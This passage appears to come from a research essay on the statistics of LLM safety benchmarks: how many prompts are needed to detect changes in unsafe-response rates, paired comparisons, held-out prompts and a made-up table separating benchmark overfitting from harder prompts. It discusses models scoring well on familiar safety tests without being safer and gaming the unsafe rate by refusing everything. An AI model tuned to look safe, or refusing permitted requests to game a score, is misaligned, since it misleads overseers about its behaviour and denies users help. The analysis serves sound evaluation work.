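With 450 harmful prompts, a team would usually notice an unsafe rate that doubles from 5% to 10%, but would often miss a rise from 5% to 7%. Only 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe, so a team that relies on it alone could easily miss an increase from 10% to 17%.

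Testing both models on the same prompts makes smaller gaps detectable, because most prompts will get the same verdict for both models and only the rest carry information about the difference. If the verdicts differ on a share $q$ of $n$ prompts, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is roughly $2.8\sqrt{q/n}$. With 450 prompts, that is 3.7 percentage points if 8% of verdicts differ and 2.6 if 4% do.

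Latif and colleagues found a 3.7-point gap between the final Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, which came to 16 of 436 prompts. They tested both models on the same prompts, and the gap was larger than the margin of error for that paired comparison. If they had used a different set of prompts for each model, a study of that size would have missed a true gap of 3.7 points about one time in three.

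Small changes take far more prompts to detect reliably. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 prompts for each model if each gets a separate set. A paper with 450 prompts should therefore say "we found no large change" and give the margin of error, rather than "safety was unaffected". These figures account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for a biased judge or harms the benchmark leaves out.

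### When a reported score becomes a target

Some researchers worry that routine reporting would make safety scores useless. Once a score appears on every leaderboard and model card, developers will train for it, and it may rise while the model's behavior hardly improves. Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing and the history of chat scores give this worry some support.

Today's open recipes already train on data close to their tests. Olmo 3's preference mix includes 5,616 prompts from WildJailbreak and 5,338 from WildGuardMix. Its developers test on other prompts from the same two projects and judge the responses with WildGuard, which comes from one of them. They remove training prompts that share long runs of words with a test, which prevents simple memorization, but a model can still learn the style of a benchmark's attacks.

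Reporting an over-refusal test alongside an unsafe rate exposes the crudest way to game that rate, which is to refuse everything. But when a benchmark combines safe and unsafe prompts in one score, as XSTest does, better results on one kind can hide worse results on the other. Tülu 3 8B's XSTest score rose from 90.4 after SFT to 93.3 at the end of post-training, while its resistance to jailbreaks fell. The later stages may have reduced needless refusals, but the single score can't confirm that.

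Unseen prompts deal with subtler tuning. The developer picks a benchmark at the start, keeps it out of every decision, and runs it once on the final model. A poor result doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the unseen prompts may just be harder. A reference model that nobody tuned on either set can separate the two explanations. In this made-up example, both models do worse on the unseen prompts:

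| Model | Unsafe rate, familiar prompts | Unsafe rate, unseen prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 4% | 15% | 11 points |
| Reference model | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

Harder prompts probably account for about 3 points of the new recipe's 11-point gap between familiar and unseen prompts, and the other 8 seem to come from tuning to the familiar test. On the familiar prompts alone, the new recipe looks much safer than the reference model, but it is slightly less safe on the unseen ones.

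Developers can look at a public benchmark's prompts whenever they choose. An outside group can keep its prompts private, as AILuminate does with part of its collection, and run them on any open model without the developer's help. However, readers can't inspect private prompts for mistakes, so a mislabeled or badly worded prompt may survive for years. The group could publish each set of prompts when it retires them, so that researchers can check the old scores while models are tested on new ones.
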